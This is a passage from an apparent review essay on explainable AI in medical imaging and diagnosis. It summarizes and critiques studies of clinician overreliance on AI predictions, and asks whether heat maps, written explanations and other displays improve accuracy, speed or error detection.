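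A clinician given only a prediction must rely on her own skill to notice and correct errors. The approach therefore suits an experienced radiologist better than a junior doctor on a night shift, who may need the software more. Clinicians who always read films with the AI's result in view may also get too little practice at reading without it.

### Whether clinicians are good enough at checking

The main objection to leaving the checking to clinicians is that they may be bad at it. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians would notice that an AI was wrong when their own patients' results contradicted it. They recruited people online who said they were practicing doctors, and analyzed data from 105 in one experiment and 118 in another.

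Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as "lowly sensitive". For each patient, the physician saw this label, decided whether to give the drug, and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were worthless because the drug was no more effective in one group than in the other.

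| | Experiment 1, high sensitivity | Experiment 1, low sensitivity | Experiment 2, high sensitivity | Experiment 2, low sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Chance of recovery without it | 20% | 20% | 70% | 70% |
| Share of patients given the drug | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Physicians' average rating of the drug (0 to 100) | 69.5 | 51 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
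| Correct rating (difference in recovery, in points) | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

In both experiments, physicians gave the drug more often to the supposedly sensitive patients and rated it more effective for them. In the first experiment, they rated the reliability of the AI's classification at an average of 3.65 out of 5, between "neutral" and "somewhat reliable". Physicians who thought the AI more reliable did not prescribe significantly differently from the rest.

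In the first experiment, the physicians' own prescribing made the mistake harder to see. At the rates in the table, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would have recovered, compared with 48% of the others, only because more of them got the drug. A physician with only a rough impression of who got better would have thought the labels were right. She could find the mistake only by comparing treated patients across the two groups.

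The physicians' error in the second experiment is harder to excuse, because patients had the same 70% chance of recovery whatever their label and whatever the physician did. On average, physicians still believed that the drug worked, and that it worked better for the patients the AI had picked out.

These results are only indirect evidence about diagnosis. The physicians were choosing a treatment and had no scan, history or medical knowledge to check the label against, whereas a radiologist can look at the scan. Every group saw AI labels, so the results don't show how much of the belief in the useless drug came from the AI. Earlier research has found that people often credit a useless treatment when most patients recover anyway. No group got the same labels from another source, such as a hospital protocol, so physicians might defer to any official-looking classification, whether or not it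 came from an AI.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring may be sensible when a doctor knows nothing about the disease. Fok and Weld would probably agree, since they think people should judge reliance by whether the user had good reason to expect the AI to do better, not by whether the AI happened to be right. This reasoning is a better defense of the physicians' early prescribing than of their final ratings, which they gave after seeing all 60 patients' outcomes.

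The experiments are most relevant to monitoring. These physicians learned each outcome immediately and still did not realize that the classification was wrong. In practice, doctors learn outcomes late and sometimes never. Hospitals should therefore compile the results themselves rather than count on individual clinicians to notice that a model has stopped working.

Evidence also comes from tasks closer to ordinary practice. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) describes a study in which junior clinicians detected only 15.8% of the false statements in medical information written by GPT-4o, a language model. It also cites a randomized trial in which physicians who received error-prone advice from a language model were 76% accurate, compared with 90% in the control group. The trial's participants had completed 20 hours of training in AI, so such training is evidently not enough protection,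 though it may still help.

Ashoo also asks how much work an AI saves if the doctor has to reconstruct the whole argument to check it. This question is awkward for supporters of giving only a prediction, although software that saves no work may still be valuable as a second opinion.

### Whether explanations would make checking better

Supporters of giving only a prediction reply that poor checking justifies explanations only if explanations improve it, and explanations may make it worse. In her seminar, Ghassemi cited an experiment in which people were less likely to catch a model's obvious errors when they could see the formula behind its answer than when they couldn't. The task was to predict apartment prices, so the result may not apply to doctors. But in an experiment that tested written reasons from a language model, physicians did best with the prediction alone.

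Distrust of AI may not protect clinicians either. In Ghassemi's own research, experts rated advice as less reliable when they believed it came from an AI, but it influenced their decisions as much as it influenced those of novices, who trusted it more. In a 2021 *Science* article, covered in Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, Babic and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations produce "ersatz understanding", a false impression of understanding the model better. A clinician with that impression has less reason to re-examine the film.

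Cinà and colleagues think the remedy is better training and better design. They point out that many researchers misuse p-values, yet nobody concludes that science should give up significance testing. The comparison is weak because statisticians can say exactly what a p-value means and correct someone who misreads it, while Cinà and colleagues concede that there is no straightforward way to assess how good an explanation is. Without one, it is hard to train doctors to tell good explanations from bad ones.

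Prospective studies of whether explanations improve accuracy or reduce errors could settle much of this, but *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* reports that they remain scarce. Removing explanations improves checking only where they were misleading people. A hospital that shows predictions alone still has to measure how many of the wrong ones its clinicians catch.

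## Whether explanations save clinicians time and mental effort

Radiologists in the Collab-CXR experiment by Agarwal and colleagues were slower on average when they saw an AI's predicted probabilities, without explanations, than when they had no AI. An explanation could therefore save time compared with prediction alone and still leave clinicians no faster than they would be without AI.

### Why a prediction alone can slow a reading

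The most likely reason is that the probabilities added to the radiologists' work without removing any of it. A radiologist who sees that the AI gives a 20% chance of a collapsed lung still has to read the whole film, and then has to compare that figure with her own opinion. If each comparison took one second, 14 findings would add 14 seconds, not counting time spent rechecking any disagreements. To save time, she would have to skip part of her own reading, and a probability alone doesn't help her decide which part is safe to skip.

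This is an inference from the task, and it doesn't hold for everyone. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi analyzed only one clinician's cases, and that clinician was faster with the AI.

AI predictions also slowed novices in an experiment on eye infections, and explanations seemed to reverse only part of the slowdown. In *The Clinical Value of Explainable Deep Learning for Diagnosing Fungal Keratitis* (2021), ophthalmologists looked for fungal infection in microscope images of the cornea unaided, with an AI prediction, and with a prediction plus an explanatory map. Novices took longer per image with the prediction than without AI (p = 0.040). Adding the map made them faster than with the prediction alone (p = 0.045), but they still tended to be slower than when unaided (p = 0.092). More experienced ophthalmologists showed the same pattern, but the differences were not statistically significant.

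The novices therefore read faster with the prediction and map than with the prediction alone, but still slower than with no aid. Without the unaided readings, the study would have shown only a time saving, and without the prediction-only readings, it would have suggested that the map might be causing the delay.

The extra time may have been useful. Unaided readers raised few false alarms but missed many infections, and the researchers suggest that these readers tended to call doubtful images negative. With AI, they found more of the infections. A positive prediction may have led them to look again at images they would otherwise have dismissed quickly.

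### When marked areas shorten the search

The best evidence that explanations save time comes from screening for diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the retina's blood vessels. The earliest signs are tiny bulges in the vessels, which appear as red dots on a photograph and are easy to miss. In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked six ophthalmologists to decide whether photographs showed any sign of the disease.

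Their model splits each photograph into small overlapping patches, scores each patch for signs of disease, and averages the scores to reach its prediction. Because the prediction comes directly from these scores, the researchers needed no separate method to explain it. The ophthalmologists did one task without AI and one with the model's prediction and confidence. In a third task, they also saw up to 12 boxes around the patches with the strongest evidence. Each task had 60 photographs, 15 of which the model had misclassified.

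| | No AI | Prediction and confidence | Prediction, confidence and boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per photograph, all eyes | 15.2 seconds | 15.9 seconds | 11.7 seconds |
| Healthy eyes | 15.8 seconds | 16.3 seconds | 11.2 seconds |
| Mild disease | 15.2 seconds | 17.5 seconds | 12.1 seconds |
| Moderate disease | 13.8 seconds | 11.7 seconds | 10.1 seconds |
| Accuracy, all eyes | 61.1% | 75.8% | 78.6% |

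The prediction brought most of the improvement in accuracy but saved no time. Adding the boxes cut the time by 4.2 seconds per photograph, or about a quarter. Accuracy rose by a further 2.8 points, but that could easily have been chance. At these speeds, an ophthalmologist would grade 200 photographs in 39 minutes instead of 53.

This task suits explanations unusually well because the ophthalmologist can enlarge the area inside a box and see whether it contains a lesion. When three ophthalmologists marked the lesions on a separate sample of 65 photographs, well over 90% of the model's boxes contained one. The boxes saved about five seconds on photographs of mild disease, where the signs are hardest to find. On moderate disease they saved 1.6 seconds, a difference that chance could explain.

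The saving on healthy eyes is harder to explain, because a box can't show that the rest of the retina is clear. Readers may have stopped once they had checked the boxes and found nothing convincing. That would be safe only if the model rarely missed lesions, and Djoumessi and colleagues did not measure what share of all lesions their boxes covered. Their argument that a diagnosis doesn't require finding every lesion applies when disease is present, but not when an ophthalmologist declares an eye healthy, because that means it has no lesions.

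When the model was wrong, readers were also faster with the boxes than with the prediction alone (p = 0.003). Their accuracy on these photographs did not change detectably, which the researchers take as a sign that the model's errors did no harm. But each task included only 90 such readings (six readers with 15 wrong predictions each), so the experiment could easily have missed a ten-point fall in the share of errors they caught.

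The time saving should be treated as provisional for other reasons too. Three of the six readers had co-written the paper and were the ophthalmologists who marked the lesions used to test the boxes. The researchers do not report randomizing the order of the tasks, so some of the speed in the third may have come from practice. Practice should have made the second task faster too, and it didn't, but the time spent reading the prediction could have hidden the effect. The statistical analysis also did not allow for differences between readers. It treated 360 readings by six people much like readings by 360 people, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

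Readers decided much faster with the boxes than with the prediction alone, but their confidence was about the same (3.6 out of 5 with the boxes and 3.7 without). Djoumessi and colleagues conclude that decision time may be a better guide to a reader's uncertainty than the confidence she reports. Measuring both is probably better, since a reader can decide quickly either because the evidence is clear or because she has stopped looking for it.

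### When explanations give clinicians more to look at

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) found that dermatologists did more visual work when the AI explained its predictions. They tracked the eye movements of 76 dermatologists as each judged 16 magnified images of skin lesions, half of them melanomas and half harmless moles. The dermatologists first saw each image with only the AI's prediction. At least two weeks later, they saw the same images in the same order, this time with an explanation that named and outlined the visible features behind the prediction.

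The researchers counted fixations, the brief pauses in which the eyes rest on one spot. More fixations can mean the viewer is uncertain or having trouble finding something. When dermatologists agreed with the AI, they averaged 14.2 fixations per image with the prediction alone and 16.7 with the explanation. When they disagreed, they averaged 19.6 with the prediction alone and 22.7 with the explanation. The increase with explanations appeared both among the 51 dermatologists tracked by webcam and among the 25 who wore a more precise eye tracker.

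Across all images with tracking data, the explanation added about 2.5 fixations per image. Fixations lasted about 0.3 seconds on average, so this would amount to less than a second of extra looking. Even this small increase is hard to offset, because dermatologists disagreed with the prediction in only 109 of 753 readings in the first phase. To make up for 2.5 extra fixations on every image where they agreed, an explanation would have had to save about 15 on every disputed image, and those took fewer than 20 to begin with.

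The explanation saved no effort on images where dermatologists disagreed with the AI. They made 5.4 more fixations when they disagreed than when they agreed if they saw only the AI's prediction, and 6.0 more if they also saw the explanation. Chanda and colleagues suggest that dermatologists may have spent their effort on understanding the AI's reasons instead. They propose that software could offer further detail only when it detects hesitation, such as a long look at one part of the lesion. Like explanations that clinicians open only when they disagree with the software, this would not help with mistakes that clinicians make confidently.

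Fixations are an imperfect measure of mental effort. The explained display had more on it, so dermatologists may have looked around more without thinking harder. The researchers also note that an eye tracker records where someone looked but not why. More experienced dermatologists made fewer fixations, although they gained no more or less accuracy from explanations than less experienced colleagues.

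The extra looking came with more accurate diagnoses. Balanced accuracy, which averages the share of melanomas and the share of moles that a dermatologist gets right, rose from 79.9% with the prediction alone to 82.7% with the explanation (p = 0.013). Over 16 images, that is roughly one more correct answer for every two dermatologists. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The gain was 3.2 percentage points in the webcam group and 2.3 in the smaller group, where it was not statistically significant.

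Every dermatologist saw the predictions without explanations first, so some of this gain may have come from having seen the images before or from growing used to the task. Chanda and colleagues cite research showing that doctors remember few of the medical images they have seen, but that research concerned radiology, and a second attempt can be better for reasons other than memory. This objection applies less to the finding about effort, because familiarity should have reduced the number of fixations in the second phase, but the number went up.

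The content of the explanation may also have mattered. In an earlier experiment by members of the same group, explanations did not significantly improve accuracy. The dermatologists in that experiment saw every feature the model had detected, including those detected with low confidence, and also had to rate their own confidence and trust. The 2025 version showed only the explanation with the highest model confidence. The researchers think the shorter display was less confusing, but they had also changed the model and the task, so it is unclear how much the display contributed.

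Explanations also took up more time in a study of sleep recordings. To diagnose sleep apnea and similar disorders, technicians called scorers review hours of brain-wave and breathing signals and mark each arousal, or brief awakening. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, eight professional scorers worked on four recordings, each covering about three hours of sleep. For two of the recordings, they had the software's suggested arousals from the start. They marked the other two unaided, then reviewed them with the software's suggestions as quality control.

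In each pair, one recording came with suggestions alone and the other with explanations. The explanations included a curve of the model's confidence over time, the threshold above which it made a suggestion, the most likely moment of onset, and charts of the signals that had influenced it most. Scoring took longer with explanations than with suggestions alone. It also took longer when scorers used the model for quality control than when they had its help from the start, as one would expect when they go through a recording twice.

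One scorer saved time with unexplained suggestions by checking only the parts of the recording that the software had marked. This scorer would not have caught any arousals that the software missed. Clinicians can therefore save time with AI because checking is easier or because they check less, and measuring time alone does not show which.

The researchers argue that explanations were worth the extra time at the quality-control stage, where they report an improvement of about 30% over suggestions alone. They measured performance by the F1 score, which is high only if a scorer finds most of the real arousals and marks few false ones, and divided each scorer's F1 score by the software's own on the same recording. Before this adjustment, the scorers averaged 0.59 with explanations and 0.52 without, an advantage of about 13%. The rest of the reported improvement comes from the adjustment, because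 the software did worse on the recording with explanations (0.66) than on the one without (0.75).

When the software helped from the start, the scorers' unadjusted average was lower with explanations (0.54) than without (0.58). Each kind of help came with a different patient's recording, so the study cannot fully separate the explanation's effect on accuracy or time from the recording's. Adjusting for a harder recording is reasonable, but a recording that is hard for the software may not be equally hard for people.

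All these scores also depend on what counts as a real arousal. The researchers used the hospital's original markings as the standard, and the model had been trained on those same markings. When they switched to a consensus that included the participants' own unaided markings, quality control with AI did not improve F1. Across two recordings, each scorer found an average of about 13 more real arousals but also marked about 34 more false ones. Scorers added more events with explanations than without, which suggests that explanations made the software's suggestions more persuasive, whether or not the suggestions were right.

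These scorers agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance would predict. In such a task, an explanation can hardly help a clinician settle whether a suggestion is correct, because experts looking at the same signals could not settle it either. The ophthalmologists had a much clearer question, which was whether a box contained a lesion. This difference may explain why explanations saved time in one task and added time in the other, though the studies differ in too many other ways for a direct comparison.

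### How the layout affects effort

The same reasons can take more or less work to read depending on how the software presents them. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared four layouts: a decision tree, a flowchart, a table and highlighted text. In the study, 22 general practitioners each reviewed 40 simulated cases of lung lesions that might be cancer, tuberculosis or inflammation. They had 90 seconds to study each case, then saw a conversational AI's diagnosis with its explanation and chose among three possible answers.

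The researchers timed doctors from when they reached the AI's answer, so the times are closer to the verification burden than times for the whole diagnosis would be. They also varied the order of the conditions between doctors, which reduces the effect of practice on the results. After each set of five cases, the doctors filled in the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire about how demanding a task was.

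The layout of the explanations affected how long doctors took and how much effort they reported. Doctors found decision trees the least demanding and took longest with flowcharts, both when the AI was reliable and when it made more mistakes. But they trusted highlighted text most and preferred it overall. Highlighting keeps the evidence in the patient's notes, where doctors can read the text around it, and they may find that worth some extra effort.

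The layout had no significant effect on accuracy. The doctors averaged 97.5% with the more reliable AI and 95.5% with the less reliable one, so there was little room for any layout to improve their answers. Easier reading would still help even if accuracy stayed the same. However, every doctor saw an explanation in every case, so the experiment shows which explanations were easier to use, but not whether even the easiest took less work than a prediction alone.

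These studies each timed one isolated task. A few seconds saved assessing a photograph matter little if the clinician then spends a minute recording why she overrode the AI. *Efficiency Pitfalls of Explainable AI in Clinical Diagnostic and Treatment Human-AI Workflows* (2026) examines how explanations affect ophthalmologists' efficiency in treatment as well as diagnosis.

### Time saved on writing

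Some AI tools draft the report as well as making the diagnosis, which can make their explanations look more useful than they are. In 2025, the chip maker NVIDIA reported that radiologists using its chest X-ray model needed about 2.5 minutes for an abnormal case, down from about 5.5. But the radiologists also received a pre-filled report, so the three-minute difference includes time saved on writing as well as any time saved on checking.

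Suppose a radiologist spends 1.5 minutes examining an abnormal film and four minutes writing about it. If she corrects a draft in one minute instead, her total falls from 5.5 minutes to 2.5, even though she examines the film for just as long. If correcting the draft takes only half a minute, she could spend an extra half minute checking and still finish in 2.5 minutes. NVIDIA's result is therefore compatible with explanations that save time, make no difference or slow the radiologist down.

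Most of the time saved is more likely to have come from writing than from examining the film. Radiologists at Yongin dealt with a flagged film in under 20 seconds on average. NVIDIA's readers evidently had a longer task, but three minutes is a lot to save on examining one film. To isolate the explanation's effect, researchers would have to give every radiologist the same draft, with or without the model's reasons, and time reading and editing separately.

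Where the time is saved matters for safety, though a hospital may not care if the reports are just as good. A radiologist can spend less time typing without harming the patient, but spending less time examining the film may mean checking less. A pre-filled report could also discourage checking, since accepting a finished sentence is easier than deciding what to write.

Drafts don't always save time either. In a 2026 pilot, three physicians reviewed AI-generated reports for 24 cases of chronic disease. They changed only about 8% of the text but did not clearly save time, because they still had to check everything. Physicians can't know in advance what will need changing, so they have to read the whole report. Reading a 500-word report takes about two minutes, and checking facts against the patient's record adds to that.

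A pilot this small could have missed a moderate saving, but it shows why the share of text a doctor edits is a poor measure of her workload. If the drafts improved and she changed only 2% of the text, she would make fewer corrections but have just as much to read. An explanation attached to every sentence would give her more to read, so it could save time only if it made the facts quicker to confirm, for example by linking a laboratory value to the original result.

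### The time and effort studies compared

Only four of the studies below compared AI predictions with and without explanations. Explanations saved time in two of them and added time in one. The fourth, the melanoma study, measured eye movements instead of time.

| Study | Comparison | Time | Mental effort | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collab-CXR (Agarwal and colleagues) | Prediction alone against no AI | Longer with the prediction | – | – |
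| *The Clinical Value of Explainable Deep Learning for Diagnosing Fungal Keratitis* | Explanation against prediction alone, and both against no AI | Novices faster with the explanation than with prediction alone, but no faster than unaided | – | Improved with the prediction and further with the explanation |
| Djoumessi and colleagues | Explanation against prediction alone, and both against no AI | 11.7 seconds with the explanation, 15.9 with prediction alone, 15.2 unaided | No significant change in confidence | 78.6%, 75.8% and 61.1% |
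| Chanda and colleagues | Explanation against prediction alone, always in second place | – | About 2.5 more fixations per image with the explanation | 82.7% with the explanation, 79.9% with prediction alone |
| *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* | Explanation against prediction alone, on different recordings | Longer with the explanation | – | Better at quality control; no significant difference with help from the start |
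| Chu and colleagues | Four layouts of explanation against one another | Longest with flowcharts | Lowest with decision trees | No significant difference between layouts |
| NVIDIA's chest X-ray report | AI with a pre-filled report | Abnormal cases down from about 5.5 minutes to 2.5 | – | – |
| Chronic-disease report pilot | Physicians' review of AI-drafted reports | No clear saving | About 8% of the text edited | – |

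## Whether explanations of images help clinicians catch wrong diagnoses

A faster check is useful only if clinicians still catch the AI's mistakes. Researchers can test this by showing clinicians both correct and incorrect AI output and reporting the results for each separately.

### Heat maps on the wrong part of the X-ray

In *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues ran such a test with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each participant read nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs cannot supply enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide. Each case included the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. Participants judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive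 pulmonary disease.

The first two cases came without AI, to establish a baseline. The next six came with a model's predictions, and the last with advice from an imaginary colleague. Some of the models were standard, while others had a deliberate bias that made them systematically wrong. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see explanations, which showed where on the X-ray the model had focused, and 231 to see predictions alone. The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital physicians, reported these results:

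| What participants saw | Change from baseline | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 73% |
| Standard model, prediction alone | +2.9 points | About 76% |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 points | About 77% |
| Biased model, prediction alone | −11.3 points | About 62% |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points | About 64% |

The explanations recovered only 2.2 of the 11.3 points lost to the biased predictions, and the difference was not statistically significant. Most of the loss came from participants diagnosing diseases that the patients did not have.

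The biased models' explanations highlighted areas of the X-ray that had nothing to do with the disease. The researchers meant this flaw to be obvious, and Jabbour expected participants to notice it and disregard the predictions. Participants could have scored about 73% by ignoring the AI, so lack of diagnostic skill doesn't explain the result.

One likely reason is that the participants treat patients rather than read X-rays for a living. The researchers acknowledge that other clinicians might have understood the explanations better. A clinician also has to know that a misplaced highlight is a sign that the model is unreliable, but not evidence that the patient's lungs are clear. Someone who has never learned how these maps work might take it for a technical quirk.

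Participants were slightly more accurate with explanations than with predictions alone, whether the model was standard or biased. With predictions alone, the losses from biased models would cancel out the gains from standard ones if about 20% of cases came from a biased model. With explanations, that figure would be about 33%. These differences are too uncertain to rely on, but there was no sign in the experiment that explanations made participants more likely to accept wrong predictions.

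The survey ran from April 2022 to January 2023, so its models are now old. A better model would rely on the wrong part of an image less often, but the experiment tested how clinicians react when a model clearly does so, and better software doesn't change that reaction.

Wrong predictions can do far more damage than they did here. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions they believed came from an AI. They used BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5%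 among very experienced ones. An explanation that reliably exposed errors could therefore prevent many wrong ratings.

### Marked regions compared with typical cases

Jabbour and colleagues tested only one kind of explanation. Prinster and colleagues compared two in *Care to Explain?*, a 2024 study in *Radiology*. They showed chest X-rays with simulated AI advice, which was sometimes wrong, to 220 physicians from radiology and internal or emergency medicine. One group saw explanations that marked the relevant region of the X-ray, and the other saw comparisons with typical cases of the suggested diagnosis.

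| | Region marked | Typical cases shown |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians' accuracy when the AI was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Physicians' accuracy when the AI was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Physicians who saw marked regions also sided with or against the AI more quickly, whether or not its advice was correct. The researchers call this speed "simple trust".

Marked regions are the better choice for overall accuracy. Physicians who saw them were 7.5 points more accurate than those who saw typical cases when the AI was right, and 2.5 points less accurate when it was wrong. Typical cases would therefore give better overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than three-quarters of the time. But neither explanation protected physicians well against wrong advice, as both groups got about three-quarters of those cases wrong. Because every physician saw an explanation, the experiment can't show whether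 they would have done better with the advice alone.

The wider literature is somewhat more favorable to examples. In a review by Ud Din and colleagues, several studies linked explanations based on examples or medical concepts to better decisions and better opinions of the AI. Heat maps and similar methods more often improved clinicians' opinions, but their effects on decisions were less clear. The reviewers call the evidence "methodologically fragile", and the figures from Prinster and colleagues are a reason not to assume that examples are always better.

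### Optometrists who did worse than the software

Clinicians can also fail by overriding an AI that is more accurate than they are. Glaucoma damages the optic nerve, often without symptoms, and optometrists have to decide which patients need to see a specialist soon. Gomez, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The explainable AI dilemma under knowledge imbalance*, tested AI advice on these referrals with 87 optometrists, who were 51% accurate on their own and 60% accurate with AI. The AI alone was 80% accurate. Explanations did not raise the optometrists' accuracy.

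A 2024 preprint of the study, *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short*, describes the design. For each of 20 patients, the optometrist chose between referral within three months, referral in three to 12 months and no referral for now. She could see the patient's clinical data, a visual field test, and measurements and charts from a retinal scan. She judged five patients unaided, five with an AI recommendation alone and five with each of two kinds of explanation.

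The AI relied partly on images, but neither explanation was a heat map. One was post-hoc and listed the three features that had most influenced the recommendation, such as a thin nerve layer, without showing how much each had mattered. The other was a scorecard from an interpretable model. In the example given, a patient started with 470 points, lost some for each risk factor and ended with 342. Any score below 395 meant an urgent referral, so the optometrist could check the sum herself. The researchers used only patients for whom both models made the same recommendation, so the two displays gave the same advice with different explanations.

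The post-hoc explanations made optometrists more likely to follow wrong recommendations, and both kinds of explanation moved their answers closer to the AI's. A list of feature names is easy to agree with, since a thin nerve layer is relevant to almost any glaucoma patient. The scorecard at least showed how close a patient was to the threshold, which may be why the published summary attributes the extra overreliance only to the post-hoc explanations.

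According to the preprint, optometrists agreed with the AI more than 76% of the time. On average, they were 60% accurate with an AI that was 80% accurate. If agreeing means that their final answers matched the AI's, they must have followed more than 80% of its wrong recommendations but only about 70 to 75% of its right ones. In that case, they were no better at spotting its errors than if they had overruled it at random.

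The study's design may explain part of this poor result. Two different models had made the same mistake on the patients given wrong recommendations, so those patients' test results were probably misleading. An optometrist could have made the same error unaided, and an explanation that pointed to the same test results would not have helped her. Only one of the five patients in each condition had a wrong recommendation. The researchers also counted a referral as correct if it matched the timing of the patient's surgery, which can depend on more than the state of the eye.

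The preprint's title claims more for explanations than the experiment supports, because the rise from 51% to 60% came from comparing AI with no AI. The published paper concludes that explanations created uncertainty about when to trust the AI.

### Clinicians who gain and clinicians who lose

Average performance can stay the same even when explanations help some clinicians and hinder others. In the melanoma eye-tracking study by Chanda and colleagues, for instance, some dermatologists improved with explanations and others got worse. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) examined such differences among nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar, who estimated fetal age from ultrasound images.

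Each participant judged 65 images in each of three stages. They worked unaided in the first stage, saw the model's estimate in the second, and also saw an explanation in the third. The explanation matched parts of the image to parts of images from the model's training data, much as a clinician might reason that a fetus looks like the 30-week fetuses she has seen before.

| | Average error |
|---|---|
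| Clinicians unaided | 23.5 days |
| Clinicians with the model's estimate | 15.7 days |
| Clinicians with the estimate and explanation | 14.3 days |
| Model alone | 9.4 days |

The further improvement with explanations was not statistically significant. The study could easily have missed a modest benefit, because it had only ten participants and used a statistical test that assumed different people had completed each stage.

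Participants reacted very differently to the explanations. One agreed with the model on 49% of images before seeing explanations and on 98% afterward. Another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%. Two agreed with the model on every image in both stages. Some wrote that the explanations helped, while others found them confusing or thought the model did not judge images as a clinician would.

The researchers could not use participants' age, experience or earlier opinions of AI to predict who would benefit. However, participants who afterward rated the explanations more helpful had generally improved more (r = −0.74 between that rating and the change in their error). This suggests that a hospital could let clinicians try explanations and then choose whether to keep seeing them. But ten participants are too few to settle this, and in other experiments clinicians have preferred explanations that misled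 them.

Nicolson and colleagues also measured reliance by comparing each clinician's accuracy with the model's. They counted reliance as appropriate if a clinician moved toward the model's estimate when it was better than her own, or ignored it when it was worse. Appropriate reliance rose from 65.8% without explanations to 69.2% with them, a difference that chance could explain. The clinicians still became slightly more confident.

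With explanations, the sonographers underrelied on the model more often than they overrelied on it, as expected when a model is much more accurate than its users. The task was also unfamiliar, because sonographers normally estimate a fetus's age by measuring it rather than by eye. They may therefore have had more reason to defer to the model than in their ordinary work.

### Good explanations of wrong answers

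An explanation can be right or wrong independently of the diagnosis it comes with. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, separated the two in an experiment with 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. For each of 80 X-rays, the AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant said whether it was definitely present, maybe present or not present.

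The AI was right 70% of the time. Participants saw 20 films with the AI's suggestion alone, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a short written explanation, and 20 with both. The researchers told them that each display came from a different AI, but the same model made all the suggestions.

Three radiologists rated how much of each explanation was medically correct, on a scale from 1 to 7, not how faithfully it reflected the model's workings. An explanation can describe the X-ray accurately and still support the wrong diagnosis. For example, the AI might suggest bleeding in the lungs, and the explanation might mention hazy patches on both sides that are present but caused by heart failure. A doctor who checks the explanation against the X-ray will find that it is accurate and may therefore accept the diagnosis.

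Kayser and colleagues sorted the cases into four groups:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **More accurate explanation** | Convincing: the doctor has good reason to accept the finding | Misleading: true details make the wrong finding believable |
| **Less accurate explanation** | Confusing: the doctor may reject a correct finding | Revealing: the poor reasons expose the error |

The results mostly fit this account. Across the cases where a good heat map supported a wrong AI finding or a poor map undermined a correct one, participants were 4.9 points less accurate than they would have been with no explanation.

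Written explanations were more persuasive than heat maps but less useful for telling whether the AI's diagnosis was right. Across all cases where the AI was wrong, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with text than with heat maps. When the AI was wrong but the text was fairly accurate, they were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than with no explanation. When the AI was right but the text was poor, they were more accurate than with a heat map, because they were more willing to accept the AI's answer despite the poor text.

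When the quality of the explanation matched the correctness of the AI, participants given both text and a heat map were 7.1 points more accurate than with text alone and 4.5 points more accurate than with a heat map alone. Text can name what the AI has supposedly found and a heat map can show where, so a doctor who has both can look for that feature in that place, and has a reason to doubt the finding if it isn't there.

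Across all the cases, accuracy did not differ significantly among the four displays. This may understate how much explanations help in ordinary use, because the researchers chose films so that good and bad explanations were about equally common, whereas wrong suggestions normally come with worse explanations. Mismatches between the quality of an explanation and the correctness of the suggestion would therefore be less common in a hospital than in the experiment, but the remaining misleading cases would still be the hardest for clinicians to catch.

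Participants' preferences poorly predicted which explanations helped them. They ranked the written explanations highest and the heat maps lowest, and on average thought the AI with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text. They also took longer to decide when given explanations. They averaged 36.0 seconds per film with the AI's suggestion alone, 39.6 with a heat map, 42.8 with text and 43.1 with both. Over 100 films, using both would add about 12 minutes.

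The model in this experiment used a 2017 image network design and was only moderately accurate. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but a true description attached to a wrong diagnosis would mislead doctors whichever model produced it. The software's age doesn't seem to explain the disappointing results, since HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that clinicians in a 2026 dermatology experiment did best with the prediction alone.

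### Experiments in which heat maps helped

Some experiments have found that heat maps help radiologists catch errors. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes one led by Filippo Pesapane at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms unaided, then with AI recommendations, and finally with recommendations and heat maps, with at least a month between readings. The researchers secretly changed 30% of the recommendations by one category on a scale like BI-RADS.

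| | AI alone | AI with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a wrong recommendation seen before deciding | 36.1% | 17.8% |
| Changed a correct first answer to match a wrong recommendation | 33.9% | 17.2% |

Heat maps helped less experienced radiologists most. When these radiologists saw a wrong AI recommendation before deciding, they followed it 41.7% of the time without a heat map and 20.0% of the time with one. This large drop is the opposite of what critics of explanations would predict.

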